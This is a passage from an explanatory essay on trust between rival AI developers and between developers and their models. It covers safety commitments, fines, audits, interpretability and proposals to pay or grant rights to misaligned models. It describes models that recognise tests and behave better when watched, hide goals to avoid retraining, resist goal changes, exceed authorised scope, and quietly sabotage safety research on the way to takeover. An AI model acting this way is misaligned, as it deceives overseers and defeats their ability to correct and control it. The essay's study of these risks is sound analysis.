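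Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. AI developers bear less of that cost because their customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the people it might harm are not customers, and the harm could exceed what the company could pay.

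Hardin's kind of trust, in which one party looks after another's interests because it values their relationship, is unlikely to help much. A and B may both fear a disaster, but they can share that interest without valuing their relationship, and most companies would be glad to see a rival go out of business.

### What a published commitment reveals

A developer can try to show its disposition by making public commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which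 said the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. But in February 2026 Anthropic released Version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had done little, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards also seemed impossible for any single company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protecting a model from the most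 capable state hackers is "currently not possible."

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the main justification was a collective action problem. The risk depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Anthropic was therefore in the position of developer A, which is willing to be careful only if others are too.

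Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will publish safety goals and grade its own progress, but it calls these goals "nonbinding." It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He adds that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. People also disagree about what earlier such commitments meant. One participant in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when other developers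 delay too.

Anthropic's compliance with its scaling policy before 2026 gave rivals only weak evidence of its disposition, because complying required fairly little sacrifice. The company says it introduced the safeguards it needed at reasonable cost, so an opportunist might have introduced them too. The policy was also easy to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists four earlier versions, and Anthropic updated its page on the policy again in May 2026.

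Dropping the pledge was more informative, but mainly about whether Anthropic would pause alone. Suppose a rival had assigned a probability of 0.2 to Anthropic pausing alone, 0.5 to it pausing only if others did, and 0.3 to it being an opportunist. A company that would pause alone would have kept the pledge, while the other two kinds would drop it once it became expensive and nobody else had joined in. After the announcement, the probability that Anthropic would pause alone falls to zero, but the probability that it would join a general pause falls only from 0.7 to about 0.63. If an opportunist is half as likely to announce such a change openly and in advance, the probability that Anthropic would join a general pause instead rises to about 0.77.

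Anyone who had counted on Anthropic to stop on its own had good reason to reconsider, but a rival considering a joint slowdown learned little. Mowshowitz's criticism matters more for future promises. If a company can rewrite its policy when keeping it becomes burdensome, its rivals should expect that it could leave a joint slowdown in the same way.

OpenAI made a different promise in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building highly general AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that description, so outsiders would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

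More recently, people at AI companies have called for joint action. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary, and said that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory from Google nevertheless thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September that AI development needs to slow down.

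Calls for restraint can help companies discover that they share a concern, which Askell and colleagues consider important for starting cooperation. But they are weak evidence of what any company will do. A developer that intends to race also wants its rivals to be careful, so it has the same reason to call for restraint as a sincere one.

### What a fine can deter

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system.

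*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding." The legal penalty *F* in the condition *q* × *F* ≥ *g* is therefore zero, so the law would not deter an opportunist even if auditors caught every breach. A company that broke the accord might still lose customers or prompt Congress to pass a law. But Trump described the arrangement as corporate "self-policing," according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm adds that a new federal Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by around the start of February 2027.

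Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. If it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine deters only violations that would gain it less than €300 million.

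That company takes in €300 million in less than three days. If a new model would raise its sales by a tenth, releasing the model four weeks early would bring in about the same amount. To deter a gain of €1 billion, the Commission would have to catch more than four breaches in five. A gain above €1.2 billion would be worth the fine even if detection were certain.

The Commission can also tell a company to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Suppose the same company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and half of that income is profit. Losing the market for a year would cost it €4 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, that would deter violations that gain the company up to €1 billion. But the Commission might hesitate to impose a ban because European businesses would lose a model they depend on. A sales ban also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally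 to speed up its research.

Even these penalties might fail if progress came in a sudden leap. Askell and colleagues warn that a developer might then gain such a large advantage that customers and courts could do little to restrain it. Rivals who expected such a leap would be in something close to a one-round game. If no developer can win the race for good, they will deal with each other many times and have more reason to cooperate early.

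### When customers do the checking

Customers can punish unsafe developers too, by taking their business elsewhere. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how users and developers might adapt to each other over time. Regulation in the model is only a penalty for unsafe products, and regulators don't make decisions.

As in the model by Han, Perret and Powers, trusting means checking less often, and people tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some users always adopt the AI and some never do. Others check every round and stop using it if the developer was unsafe. Some of these check less often after three safe rounds, like the trusting cooperators in the earlier model. A new type stops using the AI after three unsafe rounds and then checks only a quarter of the time. A developer either pays an extra cost *c* to make its product safe or risks a penalty *v* for selling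 an unsafe one.

Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last.

- **Nobody uses AI, and developers make it unsafe.** This can last if unsafe AI harms its users.
- **Everybody uses unsafe AI.** This can last if even unsafe AI benefits its users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- **Everybody uses safe AI.** This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

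The safe outcome again requires that developers lose more by cheating than they gain. But a large penalty may not be enough, because if unsafe AI harms its users, the first outcome can also last, whatever the penalty, and a society might get stuck there. Users are more likely to reach the safe outcome if checking takes little effort.

When users can check easily, their checking can make up for a small penalty for a while. In one set of simulations, making AI safe reduced a developer's payoff by 0.5, while the penalty for unsafe AI reduced it by only 0.1. A safe developer earned 3.5 a round from each user. An unsafe developer earned 3.9 a round from a user who never checked, but a user who checked left after the first of ten rounds, so the developer averaged only 0.39 a round from that user. With these payoffs, if everyone starts out using the product, a developer earns more from unsafe AI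 only when more than about 89% of users never check.

In these simulations, developers became safe when checking them barely reduced users' payoffs. When checking reduced payoffs by 0.5, users repeatedly checked less once developers behaved well, then checked more after developers began to cheat. When it reduced payoffs by 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users then gave up AI.

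The model leaves out any race between developers for a prize that only one of them can win. It also leaves out harm to people who don't use AI and the possibility that the regulator is slow or corrupt. It is therefore better evidence about whether customers and penalties could keep developer B careful than about whether A and B could trust each other. But if A knows that B's customers are watching, it has more reason to expect B to be careful. At present most customers can't inspect an AI system's safety themselves, so somebody else has to do it for them.

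### Letting outsiders look inside

VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. The tests show each company how its rival's existing models behave, but not how much care the rival is taking with the next one.

Independent evaluators can see more of a developer's conduct than its rivals can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. But each company decided which of its private information METR could publish, so METR could not always tell that company's rivals what it had learned.

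In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

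Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

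Evaluators like these mainly help with detection, and their right to report a refusal makes it harder for a company to hide bad news by staying silent. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed on what they would study, so a rival still can't be sure about work the evaluators don't see. The evaluators also can't impose a penalty.

Admitting outside evaluators may also be evidence of a company's disposition, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by letting them in. The evidence is strongest when few companies do this. Six companies have now agreed to use an outside auditor or evaluator, so having one no longer sets a company apart unless it grants more access than the others do.

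The accord also leaves a lot of room for weak audits. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Researchers also told NPR that tests often can't predict how a model will behave in the real world, so even an honest auditor may miss important problems.

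If a company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, its rivals have little reason to believe a good report. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such audits, calls this part of the accord a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Dasgupta's account raises the same question about every enforcer. The nuclear industry offers a partial answer. Askell and colleagues say that American nuclear operators have inspected one another more successfully than chemical companies have policed themselves, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions. AI auditors could similarly supply evidence to the European Commission, which can punish a company but first has to establish what it did.

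Evaluators and auditors see only what a developer lets them see. Technical verification would let rivals or governments check for themselves whether a company was training a model it had agreed not to train. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), a Greek report on the July statement, says Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown would need a verifiable international agreement. But companies can train models with equipment that other countries find hard to monitor. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits end.

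If A could discover within weeks that B had started racing again, being careful would be safer for A even without fines, because A could resume racing before it fell far behind. In the earlier example, cutting A's loss from 10 to 3 reduces the confidence it needs in B from 0.71 to 0.43. B would also gain less from racing, because A's restraint would end soon after B's did. A's threat to resume racing is more credible than the householder's threat never to rehire her builder, since A would want to race anyway once B did. But the threat won't deter B if B can gain a decisive lead before A notices, and carrying it out would leave both companies racing again.

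## Trust between developers and their AI models

An AI developer has to decide how far to trust its own models as well as its rivals. Developers let models write code, run experiments and operate other software, often without a person watching each step. A developer that leaves a model working overnight is much like a householder who pays her builder in advance, because both commit themselves before they can see all the work.

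A model can have a disposition whether or not it has feelings or wants anything. It is less clear whether a model has interests, or whether they would diverge from its developer's. Much of the writing on this subject is about *misaligned* models, which pursue goals their developers do not want. Some writers think that advanced models will be misaligned by default, but readers can follow their arguments without sharing that view.

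### Passing tests

Developers learn about a model's disposition mainly by testing it. They put it in situations where it could cheat, lie or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. These tests reveal less if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to detect when it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model would pass every test. A misaligned one would pass every test it recognised and fail one in five of the others. After the model passes ten tests, the probability that it is aligned is 0.90 if a misaligned model would never recognise a test, 0.74 if it would recognise one half the time, 0.55 if nine times in ten, and still 0.5 if always.

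In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that measured evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run. If these were the shares of tests that a misaligned model recognised, the probability that a model is aligned after passing ten tests would fall only from 0.90 to 0.85. But the true drop could be larger. Researchers usually detect awareness from a model's written reasoning, so they can miss recognition that the model doesn't write down. A model might also find the most important tests easiest to recognise, because opportunities to do great harm are rare in ordinary work.

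OpenAI and Apollo also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised a test. Recognising a test is not in itself a sign of misalignment, since a model could recognise every test and still behave the same way outside them.

Even a perfectly disguised test has limits. If a model's disposition is like a threshold of gain above which it would betray the developer's trust, the developer wants to know what the model would do if it could gain control of the company. The developer can't safely offer the model a real chance to do so, and a fake chance has to be convincing.

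One failed test can give a developer more reason to distrust a model than many passed tests give to trust it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This could happen because a model has a hidden goal, because it misunderstands its permissions, or because training has taught it to finish tasks regardless of the consequences. OpenAI would need to know the cause to fix the model, but it could withhold the model without knowing.

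### New versions and many copies

A person's character usually changes slowly, so their record from last year is some evidence of how they will act this year. But a developer can change a model's disposition in a few weeks by training it further. Even if the new version has the same name and manner as the old one, the developer can't assume that the old record still applies.

Even without further training, a model may act differently when someone rewords a request or gives it another kind of task. Outsiders can exploit this. In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier discusses attacks that hide malicious commands in the material a model reads. The model can't tell these commands apart from legitimate data. A developer therefore needs to know how the model responds to people who want to misuse it, as well as to ordinary customers.

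Running many copies of one model does not spread risk the way hiring many people does. If a customer hires 1,000 builders, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a cheat, she can expect about ten cheats and plan for them. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, the average number of misaligned copies is also ten, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000.

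This makes it less useful to have copies check each other. If two independent builders must both approve a job, the chance that both are cheats is one in 10,000, but if two copies of the model must approve it, the chance that both are misaligned is still one in 100. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests treating copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate.

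The calculation exaggerates the problem if copies given different tasks behave differently. Copying also has the advantage that a developer can test one copy thousands of times and learn something about all of them, which it could never do with a human employee.

### Looking inside a model

Interpretability research tries to work out what the calculations inside a model do. If it succeeded completely, models would be transparent in Gauthier's sense, and developers could see a model's dispositions without relying on its conduct. A tool that worked only some of the time would still be useful.

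Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that its model is aligned. It has a tool that detects 70 per cent of misaligned models but gives a false warning for 5 per cent of aligned ones. The developer can be about 97 per cent sure of alignment if the tool gives no warning, but only 39 per cent sure if it does. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on whether the model recognised a test.

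The tool's 70 per cent detection rate is hard to verify. Researchers can measure how often it finds goals they planted in a model, but goals that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. If the developer trains the model until the warnings stop, the training may have removed a bad goal or only the signs of it.

Developers may also be able to check a model's behavior retrospectively. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests storing a model and records of its work so that people with better tools can later check whether it sabotaged anything. The possibility of being found out might give a capable model a reason to behave well now, but it won't help a developer that has to decide today whether to rely on the model.

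### Deterring a model and correcting it

A developer can retrain a model, withdraw it or shut it down. These sanctions can deter misconduct only if the model's behaviour depends on what would happen to it, and if the model expects the sanction and cannot avoid it. The threat of shutdown, for example, has no effect on a model that takes no account of whether it will keep running.

We can ask whether a model meets these conditions without deciding whether it has a mind. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an online essay, proposes a similar test for bargains with models. The model must behave better when people offer it something, and must be sensitive to whether they keep their word. Ants meet only the first condition. You can lure them with honey, but if you take the honey away, they will still follow it next time.

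Correcting a model is different from deterring it. If a model deletes files without permission, its developer can retrain it to stop. When this works, it changes the model's disposition and so raises *h* in the formula *p* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*. Deterrence raises *s* and leaves the disposition as it was. It also depends on the model expecting a sanction, whereas retraining can work on a model that doesn't expect to be retrained.

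Correction and deterrence can conflict. If a model has goals and can foresee that its developer would change them, it has a reason to hide whatever would lead to retraining. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. A developer that retrains a model after catching it may therefore get a better model or one that is harder to catch.

Deterrence also fails if the model expects to lose everything anyway. Suppose a model would give up as much as 100 units of whatever it pursues to keep running unchanged. Its developer has a one-half chance of catching any misconduct and would then shut it down. If the model would otherwise run indefinitely, the threat deters any misconduct that would gain it less than 50. But if it thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that its developer will soon replace it regardless, good conduct preserves an expected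 value of only 5, so the threat no longer deters misconduct that would gain it more than 2.5.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening a misaligned AI with penalties would not work under present law, because the company that owns the AI can delete it at any time and would prefer a replacement whose goals better fit the company's. The AI is an extreme case of Shavell's defendant who can't pay, since it has no assets and also expects to be deleted.

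### Trusting the company instead

Schneier thinks this is the wrong place to look for trust. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is based on morals and reputation, from social trust, which is based on laws and security technologies. You can ask a friend to take a package across town because you know her, or pay the post office to take it because it is a reliable service. He says that because we use the same word for both, we mistake services for friends.

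Companies already profit from this mistake, and Schneier expects AI to make it worse. People will talk to AI systems in ordinary language, tell them intimate things and often have no alternative to using them. A system that seems to be working for you may also be working for its owner. It might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the owner.

He would hold the people and companies behind AI responsible through laws that require openness and security, with penalties large enough to matter. For now, he says, AI systems "don't have agency," and a human is always responsible for what they do. He also wants universities, nonprofits or governments to build public models as a counterweight to corporate ones.

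This seems good advice for someone choosing a hotel. She can't inspect the model's disposition or punish it, but a regulator can fine the company, so she has better reason to rely on the company than on the model's friendly manner. Schneier's distinction is less tidy than he suggests, though. One of his examples of social trust is Uber, where drivers and passengers compete for star ratings, a form of reputation. He also criticises laws such as the European Union's AI Act for regulating AI systems instead of the people behind them, yet the Act's fines fall on companies.

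Schneier's argument doesn't solve the developer's own problem of finding out whether its model is safe. A large fine gives a company a strong reason to find out, but no way of doing so. If the company can't find out, it may release a dangerous model in good faith, and the fine will come too late for anyone harmed. Salib and Goldstein add that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. Schneier partly allows for this, saying that humans may not always be responsible for everything an AI does.

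### Paying a model to cooperate

If threats don't work, a developer could try rewards. In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed paying "early schemers", misaligned models that work strategically against their developers but have no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

They imagine a model in 2028 that does most of a company's programming. It never tries to seize power, because it would probably fail, but it quietly sabotages safety research. Nobody finds out that it is misaligned, and nine months later the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. If the company had made a deal with the first model, it might have learned enough to hold back the second.

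The early model would reveal that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage, point out security flaws or help with research. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation set up to further that model's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until people could check whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The model could then direct the spending, as long as this did no harm.

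An early model might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. To get what it wants without one, it needs a later model to take over and to care about the early model's goals. The later model might have different goals, and the early one can't easily negotiate with something that doesn't exist yet. It would also struggle to secretly train a successor to share its goals, since its own developers failed to train it to share theirs even though they could work openly.

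Suppose getting everything it wants would be worth 100 to the early model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of getting it if it refuses the deal. Refusing is then worth 1. If the developer offers something worth 5, the model should accept as long as it thinks the chance that the developer will keep its promise is above one in five. A stronger model with a 30 per cent chance of getting everything it wants would refuse the same offer even if the developer were certain to keep its promise.

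The payment needed also depends on what a model wants. Some models might be nearly satisfied with very little, so a small payment would be worth 50 to them. An early model of this kind should accept if it thinks the chance of payment is above 2 per cent, and the stronger one should accept if it thinks the chance is above 60 per cent.

A developer that trades with its AI model needs to know what the model is giving it. The essay on barriers to trading with AIs separates promises that people can check immediately from those they can check only later. If a model demonstrates an ability it had been hiding, its developer can see this at once. Research that might contain a subtle error is harder to check, and a promise never to attempt a takeover is harder still. The essay is therefore most optimistic about buying evidence of misalignment.

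But paying for confessions may produce false ones. A model might claim to be misaligned because the prompt seems to invite it, or because confessing brings a reward. Redwood Research suggests paying only models that are scheming and can help, which again requires verifying their dispositions.

There may also be no deal worth making. If models improve very quickly, there may be little time between models that developers can control without a deal and models too powerful to want one. A developer might also refuse to compensate a model if it expects later models to have better goals. And if a model wants something that is very easy to provide, it may be wrong to make the model earn it.

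### Giving AI systems rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a more general bargain. They start with a game between humans and AIs that are about as capable as people and whose goals conflict with human goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutdown, retraining and total control count as human attacks. These are the payoffs, with the AIs' first.

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
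|---|---|---|
| AIs leave humans alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| AIs attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein say that today's models are too weak for this game to apply, because people can turn them off. They also acknowledge that other payoffs are possible. If AIs gained less by attacking, for example, a little mutual confidence might be enough for peace.

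One solution would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Suppose humans could still make AIs work for them, and this gave humans 3,500 and obedient AIs 1,500. AIs would prefer this to an all-out conflict that gave them 1,000, and humans would prefer it to leaving AIs alone. But the result is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep AIs from attacking, which would leave humans with at most 2,999. Humans would then do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would attack them.

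AIs might also doubt that humans would respect such a right for long. Respecting it requires humans to give something up every day and brings them no direct benefit. If humans expected AIs to become stronger, they would have a further reason to break their word early, as in Fearon's model of preventive war.

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Both sides gain from each contract, so both lose future gains if they fight. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce many small contracts that make peace more valuable.

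Trade makes peace possible on these payoffs, but it doesn't make trust unnecessary. Suppose trade would eventually add *T* to what each side gets from peace, and that an attack by either side would end it. If one side thinks the other will leave it alone with probability *p*, it should do the same when

*p* > 1,000 / (*T* − 1,000).

If *T* is 3,000, each side must be more than 50 per cent sure that the other won't attack for peace to be the better choice. If *T* is 11,000, 10 per cent is enough. If *T* is 2,000 or less, no amount of confidence makes peace the better choice. Even with a large *T*, a side that is certain of an attack should attack first.

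These rights would also make sanctions possible. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI with property and a future in which to use it has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. But an AI might use its wealth to make itself more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein discuss this risk and think the rights will probably reduce the danger overall, where they make any difference.

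The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still find work even if AIs became better at everything. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour by designing drugs loses money if it spends an hour on a task worth $20, so it should pay a person to do it instead. This shows that trade could continue, but not that the AI would gain more from trading with people than from taking their land, energy and computers. An AI powerful enough to take these resources safely might have little reason to trade.

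The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he uses a simple model to argue that, under "surprisingly weak conditions," an acquisitive superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) would not take everything it could. He draws on familiar economic ideas, such as the point that a ruler with a large stake in a country's output loses by ruining the country. The comparison holds only while people produce more for the AI than it could get by replacing them.

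### Would an AI keep its promise?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, argues against a bargain between humans and a young AI. Humans would let the AI become a superintelligence, and in exchange it would later devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future people would consider wonderful. MIRI's argument uses both dispositions and sanctions.

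1. The AI probably won't have a disposition to keep promises for their own sake.
2. Once it is a superintelligence, nobody will be able to punish it for breaking its promise.
3. Humans can't tell in advance whether it is an exception.

In support of the first premise, MIRI argues that human honour is an accident of evolution. Keeping promises helped our ancestors find partners, and natural selection could more easily produce people who disliked cheating than people who kept promises only when it benefited them. Training an AI is a different process, so MIRI doubts that it will produce the same dislike of cheating. Even people often stop honouring agreements when one side becomes much stronger, as when European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans.

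The third premise matters because a trustworthy AI would gain from the deal if it could prove itself. MIRI compares the problem to paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying it makes sense only if you are more than 80 per cent sure it works. If you can't tell good cars from bad ones, dishonest sellers bring you the bad ones, and honest sellers may be unable to sell you anything.

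Sufficiently transparent agents could escape this problem. MIRI's researchers designed a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different languages. Two superintelligences might use something similar, but people can't predict an AI's decisions well enough to join in. If the AI offered them a tool for predicting its decisions, they would have to trust the tool.

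An AI may not keep even a sincere promise. MIRI notes that most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at four. A superintelligence might likewise not feel bound by a promise that an earlier, simpler version of itself made.

The argument is strong against the bargain MIRI describes, because humans would give up their power to punish before the AI had done anything for them. It is weaker against Redwood's proposal, in which a model does useful things before people pay it. MIRI accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their training has made them talk like honourable people and this habit still governs much of what they do. Redwood adds that a model with money invested in a future under human control has a reason to want people to stay in control.

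The first premise is also less certain than the second. The essay on barriers to trading describes current models as somewhat human-like and broadly decent. MIRI would reply that these traits may not last as models become much more intelligent. We can't settle the question by observing current models, and a mistake in a deal this large might be irreversible.

### Would a developer keep its promise?

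A model also has to decide whether to believe its developer. Unless the developer lets it, the model can't sue, own the money it has earned or tell others that the developer has cheated it. A model that admits to being misaligned may lose its only advantage, while the developer keeps the information. By default, the model won't remember the negotiation.

A model may not know whether a developer's offer is real. Developers test models with invented situations and can also train them to believe false things. Suppose a model sees 100 offers to reward a confession, and 99 are tests that end in retraining. It gains 5 from the real offer, but each time it confesses it gives up its existing prospects, which are worth 1. Confessing is worth 0.05 on average, which is less than 1, so the model should keep quiet. A developer that constantly runs fake deals could therefore make its real ones worthless.

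A developer wants its tests to look real so that it can learn about a model's disposition, but this conflicts with its aim of bargaining with the model, which requires some way to show that an offer is not a test. Redwood Research suggests a rule that a developer will never lie to a model when a message contains a special marker that only the developer can produce. The developer could still run deceptive tests without the marker, but the model would have to believe that the developer would follow the rule.

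The essay on barriers to trading with AIs argues that capable models might be able to judge whether a developer's offer is genuine. A model that does AI research inside a company needs accurate knowledge of how AI works, including how hard it is to make a model believe something false. Its developer could even let it test this by trying to deceive copies of itself. The model could then look for evidence that would be harder to fake than the deal would be to honour. The essay acknowledges that people could fake all of this too, and that current models have no secure source of information. It suggests that researchers consider stopping some work on implanting false beliefs, although developers may need that work for their tests.

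A model that believes the offer is real may still doubt that it will be paid, because a developer can show it a bank balance and later take the money back. Redwood's foundation would help because the model could rely on trustees instead of the company. But the trustees might also break their word, and the law isn't designed to let an AI hold them to it. A commenter on the essay about barriers adds that technology companies have no authority to negotiate for their governments or for humanity. A small reward that the model can use at once, such as computing time for a project of its choice, avoids many of these problems.

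The developer could also let the model consider an offer without revealing anything. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests giving it a private place to think, where people can show that they aren't reading its thoughts. Another suggestion is to tell every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that taking part doesn't imply that a model is misaligned.

Reputation gives a developer a reason to keep its word to a model it will soon retire. That model can't punish the developer, but later models may learn what happened and refuse to deal with a company that cheats, much as Greif's merchants refused to employ an agent who had cheated someone else. Redwood therefore recommends making small deals with current models and paying them promptly. These payments cost little, so they may not show later models that the company would also keep an expensive promise.

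MIRI thinks people should keep their promises to AIs. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT gave fuller answers if they promised it $2,000, which they never intended to pay. MIRI thinks ChatGPT is probably not sentient but still considers these false promises wrong, because it believes fair dealing should apply to anything that can make an agreement. If a developer sincerely held this view and its models could tell, they could rely on that disposition even if they had no way to punish the developer.
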